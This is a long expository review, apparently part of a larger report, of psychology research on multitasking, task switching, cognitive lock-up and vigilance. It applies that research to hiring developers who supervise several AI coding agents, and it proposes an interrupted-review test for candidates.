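The participants did three quite different multitasks. In SynWin, they remembered letters, added numbers, reset a gauge before it emptied and listened for a high tone, all in the same few minutes. In the control tower task, they matched and replaced symbols as quickly as they could while radar blips, landing requests, coloured lights and trivia questions interrupted them. In the air traffic task, they watched between four and ten planes and had up to a minute to decide whether particular planes would get too close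 to each other.

Performance on different multitasks correlated between .27 and .48. Redick and colleagues conclude that a general multitasking ability exists. The correlations support this, but the link between tasks is loose. Even at .48, performance on one task accounts for only 23% of the variance in performance on another.

The control tower task also produced two scores, one for the main work and one for handling interruptions, which correlated at just .10. People who did a lot of the main work were hardly more likely than others to handle interruptions well, even though both scores came from the same ten minutes. Presumably, attending to one often took attention away from the other. A supervisor faces this conflict all day, reviewing one agent's work while others stop with questions, so a single multitasking score could miss a serious weakness.

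Working memory, fluid intelligence and attention control together explained 70% of the variance in the combined multitasking score. Because the three abilities overlap heavily, Redick and colleagues used relative weight analysis to divide the explained variance among them. Working memory accounted for 39.8% of the explained variance, fluid intelligence for 38.4% and attention control for 21.8%, or about 28, 27 and 15 percentage points of the total variance.

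In a further analysis, attention control and capacity (how many items a person can take in and hold briefly) accounted for the whole relationship between working memory and multitasking. Fluid intelligence still had a path coefficient of .55 after adjusting for both, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in fluid intelligence predicted a rise of .55 standard deviations in multitasking performance when the other predictors in the model stayed the same. Reasoning therefore seems to contribute something beyond holding information and staying focused.

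The air traffic task most resembles catching an agent's error, because no alarm sounds when two planes are on course to conflict and the participant has to infer this from the planes' paths and speeds. The three abilities explained 33% of the variance in this task, less than half the figure for the combined score. Fluid intelligence had the highest correlation at .55, followed by working memory at .50 and attention control at .41. Raven's matrices alone correlated at .52, which is high for a ten-minute test.

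The choice of memory test made a large difference. Operation span correlated at .18 with the air traffic score, while symmetry span, which uses patterns and positions, correlated at .39, most likely because it resembles the air traffic display. By the same reasoning, reading span would be a better test for people who supervise coding agents, although nobody seems to have tested this. For multitasking in general, symmetry span was the best single test that Redick and colleagues used. It takes 10 to 12 minutes, and accuracy on its two parts together accounted for 46.7% of the variance in the combined multitasking score.

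Other abilities add a little predictive power. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Altmann (2020) studied placekeeping, the ability to carry out steps in order without skipping or repeating any. Among 404 people, it accounted for 11% of the variance in multitasking, and it improved predictions based on working memory, fluid intelligence or perceptual speed. Placekeeping seems relevant to a developer who returns to a half-reviewed session and must remember which checks remain.

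The skills involved also depend on the task. *Measuring individual differences in multitasking ability* (Oksama, Kulomäki and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Finnish Air Force applicants monitored four meters. Some meters needed a response more often than others, so applicants had to decide which to watch most. In samples of 456 and 196 people, scores on this task correlated less with fluid intelligence than scores on a version of SynWin did. Setting priorities, which supervisors of several agents need to do, may therefore be a skill partly separate from fluid intelligence. The study did not test whether scores on the task predict performance at work.

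### Attention control compared with knowledge and speed

Redick and colleagues may have underestimated attention control, because some of their measures were the unreliable difference scores described earlier. Their Stroop-like measure had a reliability of .48. Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability*, used the Squared tests instead and compared them with tests that employers and armed forces already use.

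In the first study, 474 people aged 18 to 35 took all the tests online. These included practice versions of the Wonderlic, a short test for job applicants, and the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers vocabulary, reading and mathematics. Both mainly measured learned knowledge. The outcome was performance on SimWork, a version of SynWin in which people remembered letters, added numbers, reset a fuel gauge and clicked on squares that had rotated.

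Attention control predicted performance on simulated work (path coefficient .70). The paths for the Wonderlic (.04) and the military test (.03) were near zero and not significant. Attention control alone explained 55.0% of the variance in performance, and adding the two knowledge tests did not increase this.

These figures describe latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several tests have in common once random error is removed. An employer has only the candidates' actual scores. The individual Squared tests had correlations of .41 to .52 with average SimWork performance, and I calculate from the published correlations that a simple average of the three would have correlated at about .57. That would still be very good for about six minutes of testing, including practice. Of every 100 people with above-average test scores, about 69 would do better than average at simulated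 work.

The second study took place in a laboratory and included 321 people, many of them students. Mashburn and colleagues added two complex span tests, three simple tests of processing speed and a test battery that the US Navy uses to choose pilots. In one of the speed tests, participants decided as quickly as possible whether two strings of digits were the same. In the Navy battery, they tracked moving targets with a joystick and throttle, sometimes while listening to a stream of numbers and letters. The outcome was their performance on three multitasks, including SynWin and the control tower task.

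| Predictor | Path, online study | Path, laboratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Attention control | .70 | .31 |
| Armed Forces Qualification Test | .03 | .36 |
| Wonderlic | .04 | Not used |
| Processing speed | Not used | .45 |
| Navy pilot tests | Not used | .02 |

Attention control still predicted simulated work, but the path was less than half as large and only just significant (p = .045). Processing speed and the military knowledge test each predicted it independently. The Navy tests did not improve the prediction, and a separate analysis showed that attention control accounted for their relationship with simulated work. The final model excluded working memory because its path in an earlier model was .06 after adjustment for attention control and processing speed.

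Mashburn and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the military test did better in the laboratory. Online participants could have looked up the answers, or the test may work better among more able people, since the laboratory group generally scored higher. The average scores give slight support to the first explanation. The laboratory group did better on every test the two studies shared except vocabulary, where the online group was slightly ahead (20.5 correct answers against 20.1), and word meanings are the easiest answers to look up. But this is weak evidence of cheating, because all the online participants were native English speakers, while those in the laboratory only had to be fluent. An employer would still be wise to supervise knowledge tests.

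Mashburn and colleagues discarded about one in ten online results on two unsupervised attention tests, Stroop Squared and Flanker Squared, because the scores were below zero. The people who got these scores had probably misunderstood the rule or weren't trying. An employer who discarded such results would be rejecting real applicants, so someone should check that each candidate has understood the instructions and let those who haven't try again.

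The results seem to conflict with those of Redick and colleagues, who found that attention control mattered least. Better tests explain part of the difference, and so do differences in what the studies left out. Mashburn and colleagues did not measure fluid intelligence, and people who do well on the Squared tests also tend to reason well, so some of the predictive power attributed to attention control may come from reasoning. In an earlier study of 171 people, Martin (2020) found that attention control improved predictions of multitasking even after adjustment for fluid intelligence, processing speed and a military aptitude battery. According to Mashburn and colleagues, fluid intelligence also made a large contribution of its own in that study. Together, the studies support testing both abilities but don't settle which matters more.

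The tests also differ in the size of the gap between men's and women's scores, which affects who gets hired. In the laboratory study, men scored higher by an average of 0.51 standard deviations on the Navy tests, 0.47 on the military knowledge test, 0.36 on the Squared tests and 0.12 on the speed tests. The participants were not a representative sample, so the comparison between tests is more informative than the size of any one gap. Since the Navy tests did not improve prediction, using them to hire for this kind of work would exclude more women without any benefit.

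### Disputes about the attention tests

Much of the evidence for the Squared tests comes from their designers. Several of them also took part in the comparison by Mashburn and colleagues, so this second study is a useful repeat but not an independent one.

More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what such tests measure. Oberauer argued in *The Meaning of Attention Control* (2024) that a test of attention control needs two conditions, one with strong distractions and one with weak ones. Without that comparison, a high score could come from good attention control, speed, good memory or efficient decision-making. This objection applies to the Squared tests, which have no low-distraction condition. *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control* calls this problem "task impurity".

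Subtracting a control condition may make a score too noisy to use, but without the subtraction the score mixes several abilities. Oberauer thinks some measures avoid this problem, such as how much a person benefits from a cue that shows where to look, or how much irrelevant speech disrupts their memory. People differ enough on these measures to produce reasonably reliable scores.

Some critics doubt that attention control is a single ability. Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* describes work by Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) and suggests that attention control may be a set of strategies that change with the situation. The designers' laboratory still defends the idea. Tsukahara (2025) presents attention control as a fundamental ability behind performance on many tasks, against theories that explain intelligence by mental speed. Lee (2026) asks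 whether working memory capacity is a separate ability or mostly a product of attention control.

An employer can ignore much of this if the new job closely resembles the tasks in the studies, because a test that mixes attention with speed can still predict a task that needs both. If the job is different, it matters how much of the prediction came from attention and how much from speed. In the laboratory study, attention control and simulated work correlated at .91 as latent variables, so people who did well at one almost always did well at the other. This may be because both depend on the same general ability. It may also be partly because both the test and the simulated work involve clicking quickly with a mouse to gain points before time runs out.

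Oberauer points out that in daily life, the things that distract people most are usually relevant to another of their goals, so noticing them can be useful. Laboratory tests, however, use distractions that are worth ignoring. For a developer reviewing one agent's code, the main distractions are the other two agents, which may need an answer. People score well on the Squared tests by ignoring distractions, so the tests may be a poor measure of how well someone judges when to attend to one.

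### From simulated work to hidden errors

SimWork's scoring shows how little the task resembles checking an agent's output. Participants earned 10 points for a correct sum and lost 10 points for every second a fuel gauge was empty. Someone absorbed in a problem who left the gauge empty for ten seconds would lose the points from ten correct sums. The best approach was to move quickly without dwelling on anything. None of the four subtasks contained a result that looked right but was wrong.

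Finding the refund error takes almost the opposite behaviour, because the developer has to stop at a result that looks finished and think of a case that hasn't been tried. Quick responses would help a supervisor keep three agents busy, but there is little reason to think they would help with this step. Processing speed had the largest path coefficient in the laboratory study, but it is probably one of the predictors that carry over least to supervising agents.

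The air traffic task is a better comparison because participants had to infer that something was wrong. But the program told them which planes to consider, which is like telling a developer to check whether the billing function handles refunds. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the largest loss came when people chose what to check, and none of the multitasks measured that choice. The air traffic task also gave a single accuracy score, which can't separate sensitivity from the response criterion.

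This makes fluid intelligence the most promising of these traits for catching hidden errors. It was the strongest predictor of the air traffic judgements and had the highest average correlation with monitoring among the cognitive traits. Thinking of an untested case also requires reasoning about a new problem. Working memory should help when a developer returns to a session and must compare the output with requirements from an hour earlier. I would rank attention control third for catching hidden errors, though it may rank first for noticing that an agent has stopped or asked a question. Spatial ability ranks near the bottom unless the agents' work is visual.

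There is also a case for testing working memory and reasoning separately. *Attention Control* (Burgoyne and Engle, 2020) describes them as strongly correlated but distinct, and possibly opposing, abilities. People need to hold on to information while it is useful and let it go once it is out of date. For example, a developer who has seen the billing tests pass needs to remember the original requirement and drop the belief that the work is finished. A span test measures how well people hold on to information, but it doesn't reward them for abandoning a wrong idea.

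The correlations in a real workplace will probably be lower than those in the studies. Redick and colleagues recruited students and other young adults with a wide range of ability. Experienced developers have been through years of education and hiring, so they differ less in reasoning, which makes it harder for a test to predict differences in their performance. They also know much more about their task than someone seeing SynWin for the first time. Redick and colleagues point out that they measured people with little practice, and that the abilities that predict multitasking can change with experience. Mashburn and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, one of the few from a workplace. In a study of financial workers, attention tests helped predict supervisors' ratings beyond what the Wonderlic predicted, although a manager's rating is very different from a count of errors caught.

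## Testing how well people switch and resume

An employer has to test for the errors people make when they switch tasks and for failing to switch when they should. Suppose a developer is halfway through checking the billing tests when the bug-fixing agent stops to ask a question that takes two minutes to answer. The developer is still thinking about the billing review, which makes it harder to take in the question. While recalling the details of the bug, the developer also starts to forget how far the review had got. Ignoring the question until the review is over would avoid these problems, but it would be a serious mistake if the waiting agent were about to overwrite a customer database.

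### Why switching takes time

To do any task, a person needs what psychologists call a task set: a goal, some rules for reaching it, and a sense of which information matters. In a typical experiment, people see a letter and a digit together, such as G7. On some trials they say whether the letter is a vowel, and on others whether the digit is even. The switch cost in time is:

average response time when the task has just changed − average response time when it has stayed the same

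Part of the delay in switching tasks comes from assembling the new task set, and the rest comes from the old one, which stays active for a while and draws attention to the wrong feature. *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (Schreuder and Mioch, 2011) describes a disagreement about why people can't avoid the delay. One theory is that some step in thinking can serve only one task at a time, so the second task has to wait. The other is that people control the timing flexibly and hold the second task back partly by choice, in which case some people might learn to shorten the delay.

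In laboratory tests, people usually respond a few tenths of a second more slowly just after switching tasks. Someone who switched between agents 100 times a day would lose less than a minute to this delay, so it can't account for the minutes that people lose when they return to real work. In a 2005 field study, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris found that 24 office workers took about 25 minutes on average to return to an interrupted piece of work. The workers spent most of that time on other work, usually two or more other tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how long they needed to recover concentration, although people often quote it that way.

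Agent users take similar detours. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users, of whom 11 moved to another work task while an agent ran and seven turned to their phones or social media. One said they always spent longer on Twitter than they intended. Afterward, a developer still has to reread the session and work out what to do next, which takes far longer than changing a task set.

Switch cost is also a poor score for comparing candidates because, like the Stroop score, it is a difference between two response times.

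### How people find their place again

The main theory of resumption is the memory-for-goals account, which Altmann and Trafton developed. A person's goals compete, and the most active one directs what the person does. A goal becomes more active each time the person recalls it, and less active as time passes. In its simplest form:

activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is how often the person has recalled the goal and T is the time since they formed it. Suppose the developer decides to test a refund, thinks of this goal three times in the next four minutes, then spends 12 minutes on another agent. T has gone from 4 to 16 minutes, so √T has doubled, and the developer would have had to recall the goal three more times to keep it as active as before. They may now recall a newer goal from the other agent's session instead. A cue such as a half-written test can remind them of the old one.

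Burgoyne, Hambrick and Altmann (2020), in *Incremental validity of placekeeping as a predictor of multitasking*, tested how well people recover their place after an interruption. In their UNRAVEL task, each letter of the word stands for one of seven steps, which people repeat in order. At U, for example, the person says whether a character is underlined or in italics, and at N, whether a letter is near the start of the alphabet. The screen never shows which step comes next. After about six steps, a typing task interrupts for about 20 seconds, and the person must then continue from the right letter.

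People chose the wrong step 23% of the time just after an interruption and 8% of the time otherwise. Burgoyne and colleagues favour the explanation that people remember the last step they did and use it to recall the next one from a memorized sequence. Someone who forgets the last step can therefore go wrong even if they know the sequence perfectly. Similarly, a developer could know every check that a billing function needs and still wrongly believe they had already tested a refund.

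### Whether placekeeping predicts multitasking

Placekeeping explained 11% of the variance in multitasking in this study, but most of that overlapped with other abilities. It explained 3.9 percentage points beyond working memory and 2.0 beyond fluid intelligence, and it added nothing significant to a general ability score based on 11 tests. Fluid intelligence alone explained 36%, so an employer with time for only one test should choose a reasoning test.

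*Explaining the Validity of the ASVAB for Job-Relevant Multitasking Performance* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2023) found a much stronger relationship in 270 students. Placekeeping correlated at .69 with average performance on three multitasking tests, compared with .63 for fluid intelligence, .51 for attention control and .49 for the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Placekeeping explained 9.6% of the variance beyond the other three measures, while attention control added a non-significant 0.4%.

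Better measurement probably explains some of the increase, because the later study used two placekeeping tests and three multitasks instead of one of each. But its placekeeping score also included how fast people learned the task and typed during interruptions, so it measured much more than remembering one's place. Only 158 students completed all four sessions. The researchers estimated the missing scores, but an analysis of just those 158 students led to the same conclusions.

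The finding has replicated, but only within one group of collaborators. Their first attempt, with 132 people, found no relationship between UNRAVEL errors and multitasking. They attribute this to a small sample, a single placekeeping measure and a multitasking test that lasted only ten minutes. Nobody seems to have tested whether placekeeping predicts how well people supervise AI agents.

The low score for attention control conflicts with the studies of the Squared tests, where attention control was a strong predictor. But Hambrick and colleagues used five attention tests, some of which were hardly related to each other after accounting for the other measures, so their result is weak evidence against the Squared tests.

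Placekeeping tests such as UNRAVEL have a practical advantage over reasoning puzzles, which are no longer new once solved, because people can't memorise the answers. When one group took UNRAVEL on two separate days, its error rate correlated almost identically with fluid intelligence both times (−.41 and −.40). That helps when only some candidates have practised for hiring tests. Placekeeping ability should matter most in jobs where people review without a written checklist, because ticking off each check reduces the need to remember their place.

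### Staying with one problem too long

UNRAVEL can't show whether a person would have chosen to switch, because the interruption takes over the screen. In real work, people sometimes stay with one problem and neglect a more urgent one, which researchers call cognitive lock-up. The standard example is Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which crashed in Florida in December 1972 while its crew dealt with a landing gear indicator. According to *Cognitive Lockup*, an aviation safety article, US investigators concluded that the crew missed the plane's descent because they had not monitored the flight instruments during the last four minutes.

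Schreuder and Mioch studied lock-up with 46 people who fought fires on a simulated ship. Participants asked up to four questions about a fire to choose the right treatment. While they worked on an ordinary fire worth one point, an urgent fire worth three points broke out. Anyone who finished the ordinary fire first was certain to lose the urgent one.

Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 11% of scenarios when they had asked one question about it, and in 43% when they had asked three. When they switched to the urgent fire, they took an average of 4.1 seconds to do so early in the task and 5.9 seconds near the end. They took 1.1 seconds to respond to a fire when they had nothing else to do.

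Lock-up was as common when participants had ample time to deal with the urgent fire and then return to the first as it was under a short deadline. With a short deadline, finishing the first fire could have been a reasonable gamble, because participants could see that switching would lose it but didn't know how long the urgent fire would last. Since lock-up was just as common without that pressure, the desire to finish explains the results better than the gamble does. For a supervisor of AI agents, the riskiest moment may be the last few minutes of a review.

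People can also switch too much. Schreuder and Mioch describe earlier experiments with ship emergencies in which overloaded people changed tasks far more often than the best strategy required. But Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015) combined 31 experiments and found that overloaded people tend to avoid switching. When they do switch, they favour tasks that are easier, more noticeable or more important. A supervisor might therefore answer one agent's simple question and leave another agent's complicated failure for later. Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, describe a dilemma between stability and flexibility, because the focus that protects a task from distraction also makes that task harder to leave.

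### Working memory and a second failure

In September 2016, the trade magazine EHS Today reported that people with better working memory were less prone to lock-up, and suggested the finding could reduce workplace incidents. The article was based on *Reaction times to consecutive automation failures* (Jipp, 2016), in which 85 students aged 18 to 39 monitored simulated cockpit displays like those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed, and for some participants an engine then failed too.

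Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted slightly faster to the first failure and had a larger advantage on the second. Jipp's working memory measure included mental flexibility, so holding information in mind may not account for all of the benefit.

The growing advantage may reflect delay carried over from the first failure as well as better switching. Someone who takes longer to deal with the autopilot will also reach the engine later, even if they switch between problems just as easily. Jipp recommends considering selection and training, but the experiment tested neither.

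Jipp's result doesn't seem to have been directly replicated. The broader link between working memory and multitasking is much more secure, because several laboratories have found it. *Strategic predictors of performance in a divided attention task* cites one study in which working memory was the most important predictor. When someone supervises agents, Jipp's result is most relevant to noticing that a second agent has failed while the first still needs help. It provides little evidence about hidden errors, because both failures appeared on the displays.

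### People who seem to lose nothing

If most people do worse when they switch tasks or share attention between them, an employer might look for the few who don't. *Supertaskers* (Watson and Strayer, 2010) tested 200 people as they drove in a realistic simulator while doing a spoken version of operation span, the memory test with equations, and compared the results with each person's performance on either task alone. Nearly everyone did worse when combining the tasks, but five people (2.5%) showed no decline on any measure.

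Only 200 people were tested, so the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. The score is again a difference between two conditions, so a few people could by chance appear to lose nothing. Watson and Strayer checked this with simulations and found more such people than chance would produce.

*On Supertaskers and the Neural Basis of Efficient Multitasking* (Medeiros-Ward, Watson and Strayer, 2014), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared the brain activity of supertaskers with that of people who had equal working memory capacity. The study was an attempt to explain the ability and could not establish how common it is. According to National Geographic, David Meyer's group at another laboratory found in the 1990s that some people could respond as fast to two tasks as to one, but only under certain conditions.

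Even if supertaskers are real, they are a poor hiring target, partly because an employer would have to test about 40 people to find one. Driving while remembering letters also means doing two things at once, whereas a developer reads one agent's work, leaves it and returns later. Someone could easily drive while remembering letters and still forget whether they had tested a refund.

### Why enthusiasm and confidence are poor evidence

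In the Air Force meta-analysis, liking to multitask hardly predicted doing it well (.06), so candidates who say they like juggling several tasks may not be good at it.

A preference for multitasking, called polychronicity, may be more relevant to overall job performance. *A meta-analysis of polychronicity* suggests that this link may have strengthened as businesses have become more complex. Someone who enjoys a fragmented day may well be happier and stay longer. That could justify asking candidates about their preference to judge whether they would like the role, but not to predict how many faults they will catch.

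Confidence is also a poor guide to multitasking ability. *Who Multi-Tasks and Why?* (Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues, 2013) found that students overestimated their own ability. Those who multitasked most in daily life tended to score worse on operation span, the test the researchers used to measure it. This gives employers a reason not to treat frequent multitasking as a qualification. But operation span is mainly a working memory test, so the study doesn't show that frequent multitaskers would be worse at every mixture of tasks.

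Claims that using several media at once damages attention have also weakened. The debate started with a 2009 study by Ophir, Nass and Wagner, which found larger switch costs in 15 people who often used several media at once than in 15 who rarely did (described in Parry and le Roux, 2021, *“Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers” Ten Years On*). But Alzahabi and Becker (2013) found that heavier users had smaller switch costs.

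Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017) then ran two replication studies on distraction. Only five of their 14 tests showed significantly more distraction among heavy users. They also pooled 39 results and found a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen heavy user would be more distractible than a randomly chosen light user about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Parry and le Roux later combined 118 measurements and again found only a small overall association.

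*Effects of media multitasking frequency on a novel volitional multitasking paradigm* describes an experiment closer to the supervisor's problem, in which people checked arithmetic while pop-ups offered them another task. Heavier media multitaskers returned to the arithmetic more slowly. But they were also slower when no pop-up appeared, so the result may have little to do with interruptions. An employer who wants to know how well candidates resume work should test this directly by interrupting them.

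### An interrupted review test

Some evidence supports testing people on a realistic mixture of tasks. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* describes a simulation for infantry squad leaders in which performance on the combined tasks predicted exam results. It is unclear whether the simulation measured multitasking in general or skill at those particular tasks. Hilla, Stefani and colleagues (2024) found that a flight simulation predicted military multitasking better than laboratory measures did.

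The employer could replay recorded sessions from three AI agents so that every candidate sees the same events. The candidate reviews one agent's billing function using eight required checks, while the other two agents sometimes stop and ask for help. Some requests should be urgent, such as a request for permission to delete files that must be answered within two minutes. Others should be trivial, and the instructions should make clear that these can wait.

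| Score | What to record | How a poor supervisor could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resume | Time from answering another agent to the first useful action on the review | Carrying on without rereading anything |
| Steps skipped | Share of required checks missed after a return, with repeated checks counted separately | Checking so slowly that other agents wait |
| Agents neglected | How long urgent requests wait, and how many pass their deadline | Leaving the review at every signal |

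The trivial requests help identify candidates who abandon the review for every message. Such people won't neglect any agent, but they will drop useful work for no reason. The employer should record how often candidates leave for urgent requests and how often for trivial ones. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* used a similar measure, timing how long 16 pilots in a flight simulator took to start a new high-priority task.

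Requests should arrive at different stages, some after two of the eight checks and some after six, because lock-up was far more common near the end of a task in the ship experiment. Candidates also need a practice round. Lock-up in that experiment fell from 34% of scenarios on the first attempt to 21% on the second, so a score without practice partly measures unfamiliarity. The drop also suggests that employers could reduce lock-up somewhat through training.

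A short test won't be enough to rank people. In the UNRAVEL study, errors after 40 interruptions had a reliability of .85. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts about .74 for 20 interruptions and .53 for eight, if the review task behaves similarly. At three minutes per interruption, 20 would take an hour. If supervisors may keep notes at work, candidates should be allowed to keep them during the test. Otherwise it will favour people with good memories over people who write things down.

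The employer should keep the three scores separate, at least until there is evidence about which of them predicts missed faults in real work. It also makes sense to plant a fault that depends on something the candidate read before an interruption, such as the rule that refunds reduce the balance. A candidate might resume quickly and complete all eight checks, yet have forgotten the rule they need to notice that the total is wrong.

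## Testing sustained attention

A review test with frequent interruptions shows how people cope when a lot is happening, but much of a supervisor's day can be uneventful. Three agents may run without trouble for an hour before one stops or submits billing tests that don't cover refunds. Sustained attention is the ability to keep noticing such events when they are rare. It is hard to test because the lapse an employer cares about may come long after a typical test ends.

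Norman Mackworth began studying sustained attention in 1943, after British radar operators had missed German submarines. In his experiment, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell sharply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, which is the standard picture of the vigilance decrement.

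### Why people miss more as time passes

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek concluded in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that no single theory fully accounts for it. The dispute matters to employers because the main explanations predict different failures in someone watching agents.

| Explanation | When a supervisor should do worst | What the records should show |
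|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Late in a long spell of difficult reviewing | Less ability to tell faulty output from sound output |
| Underload and mind-wandering | When the agents run smoothly and ask for nothing | Slow or missing responses to everything, including obvious stalls |
| A stricter response criterion | After a long run of sound outputs | Fewer catches and fewer false alarms, with sensitivity unchanged |

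According to the depletion theory, concentrating is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. Grier (2003) calls this "capacity drain". Grier also describes the rival idea of Tim Shallice and his colleagues, in which long gaps between signals in a repetitive task weaken the system that directs attention, so people stop focusing on what they are doing.

There is evidence for both the depletion and underload explanations. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance declined more over time on harder tasks, as depletion predicts. They also cite experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, which fits underload better. A moderate load may be best. In one experiment, performance fell under low and high loads but held steady in between, although researchers have not always replicated this.

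A newer explanation is that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing. This seems relevant to agent supervisors, who often have a phone and other work within reach.

The third explanation in the table is that people become less willing to report what they see. Someone who has approved 80 sound outputs in a row may need stronger evidence to question the next one. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this idea to the early 1960s and find good evidence that people often become more reluctant to report signals. It is harder to establish whether people also become worse at recognising signals. A 1995 meta-analysis found that this ability declined in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, but some of the decline may be a statistical artefact.

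d′ can falsely appear to fall when false alarms are already close to zero. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of faults in the first hour and 70% in the second, while the true false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. These figures give a d′ of about 3.6 in both hours, so only the criterion has changed. But if the supervisor sees only 50 sound outputs an hour, the most likely number of false alarms in each hour is zero. The analyst then has to substitute the same small value for zero in both hours, and d′ appears to fall by about 0.76.

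Thomson and colleagues, whose experiment Klein and Feltmate describe, tested this by making false alarms more common. People watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included other animals, which were easy to mistake for targets. Comparing responses to the two kinds of animal showed that people became more cautious about responding over time but no less able to tell the two apart.

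Later analyses have also found more lapses, in which people fail to respond. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn that many common tests produce too few false alarms to distinguish poorer sensitivity from a stricter criterion. A test of sustained attention therefore needs some correct outputs that look suspicious enough to cause false alarms.

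Having several things to do doesn't reliably prevent attention from declining over time. In Rann and Almor's experiments (*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, 2025), 123 people followed a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Some aspects of their performance declined within about 12 minutes. The pattern varied with the measure and the pace of the signals, and Rann and Almor think overload, underload and competing priorities all contributed.

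Most of these experiments use signals that disappear quickly, whereas an agent's finished work stays on the screen. In a 1971 review, Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays in view. The decline found in these experiments is therefore probably more relevant to noticing a brief notification than to finding an error in finished work, such as a wrong refund. A tired developer can still reread an agent's billing tests, but the tests won't show which cases they leave out.

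### Four drones for two hours

One simulation comes much closer to supervising agents. After about an hour of training, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew their routes automatically and sent back images for the students to check. The students also answered messages, watched for unidentified aircraft and responded to warning lights. The researchers deliberately kept the workload low, with about two events a minute.

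Students worked with two kinds of image. In the easier task, they counted green diamonds among other green shapes and had 30 seconds to confirm or correct the automation's answer. In the harder task, they had 20 seconds to check whether the automation had marked the right tanks as enemies. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun length. The automation's recommendations were right 60% of the time for about half the students and 86.7% of the time for the rest.

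The table gives the change in accuracy since the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. A negative number means that students did worse.

| Minutes | Tanks, 60% reliable | Tanks, 86.7% reliable | Diamonds, 60% reliable | Diamonds, 86.7% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
| 30–45 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.37 |
| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 | −1.05 | −0.81 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
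| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| 105–120 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Accuracy declined most clearly on the tank task with unreliable automation. The decline began after about 45 minutes, much later than in Mackworth's experiment, and grew very large before accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes. With reliable automation, the drop was smaller and shorter. Accuracy on the diamond task was back near its starting level for most of the second hour. Students also left more images unchecked after the first 45 minutes.

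The details of the curve are somewhat uncertain because students saw only seven to nine images of each kind every 15 minutes. Both groups did badly on diamonds in the same two early periods and on tanks between 75 and 90 minutes. If everyone saw the same images in the same order, some of these dips may have occurred only because the images were harder. Harder images wouldn't easily explain the gap between the groups on the tank task from 90 to 105 minutes.

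Simple depletion doesn't easily explain the late recovery, because nobody had rested. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so they probably made a final effort. The researchers suggest that resources ran down slowly and that renewed motivation made up for the shortage. Alternatively, students may have been able to do better all along but had stopped trying as hard. Their reported engagement, a mixture of energy, motivation and concentration, had fallen by 1.31 standard deviations by the end, while their average distress hadn't changed.

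Fatigue doesn't always make people rely too much on automation. On the tank task, students accepted fewer of the automation's recommendations as time passed, even when it was usually right. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. The students may have treated judging the recommendations as one more task and stopped doing it.

Personality didn't predict accuracy, neglected images or acceptance of recommendations. Students' self-ratings on the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism) had no more significant correlations with performance than chance would produce. How students felt during the last ten minutes was more closely related to their performance in the second hour. Students who were more distressed were less accurate on the tank task when the automation was unreliable, but slightly more accurate when it was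 reliable, perhaps because they tried harder on an easier task. This difference accounted for about 10% of the variance in tank accuracy.

The researchers also report that distressed students neglected more images and engaged students neglected fewer diamond images. However, the published coefficients for distress are negative, which would mean less neglect, so the direction needs checking against the data. Students rated their feelings after the session, so doing badly may have caused some of their distress. Even a strong link with distress would be of little direct use in hiring, because an employer can't measure how a candidate will feel during a future shift.

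### How traits and states can both matter

Studies have long found that personality predicts vigilance poorly. In *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources*, Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017) report that a 1982 review called the practical results of research on individual differences "disappointing". Finomore, Matthews and Warm reached much the same view in a 2008 review, although cognitive ability looked more useful by then. In *Individual differences in vigilance*, Shaw, Matthews and colleagues (2010) tested 210 people and again found that personality predicted little, though extraverts were slightly worse at detection. Ability, engagement and ways of coping were more strongly related to performance.

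The drone simulation's results are mostly consistent with the earlier research. It measured personality but not reasoning or working memory, so it provides no evidence against the correlations of .40 and .31 between those abilities and monitoring in the Air Force meta-analysis. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect of personality. With 131 participants, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .24. The meta-analysis estimated the correlation between conscientiousness and monitoring at .19, which a study of this size would miss about four times in ten.

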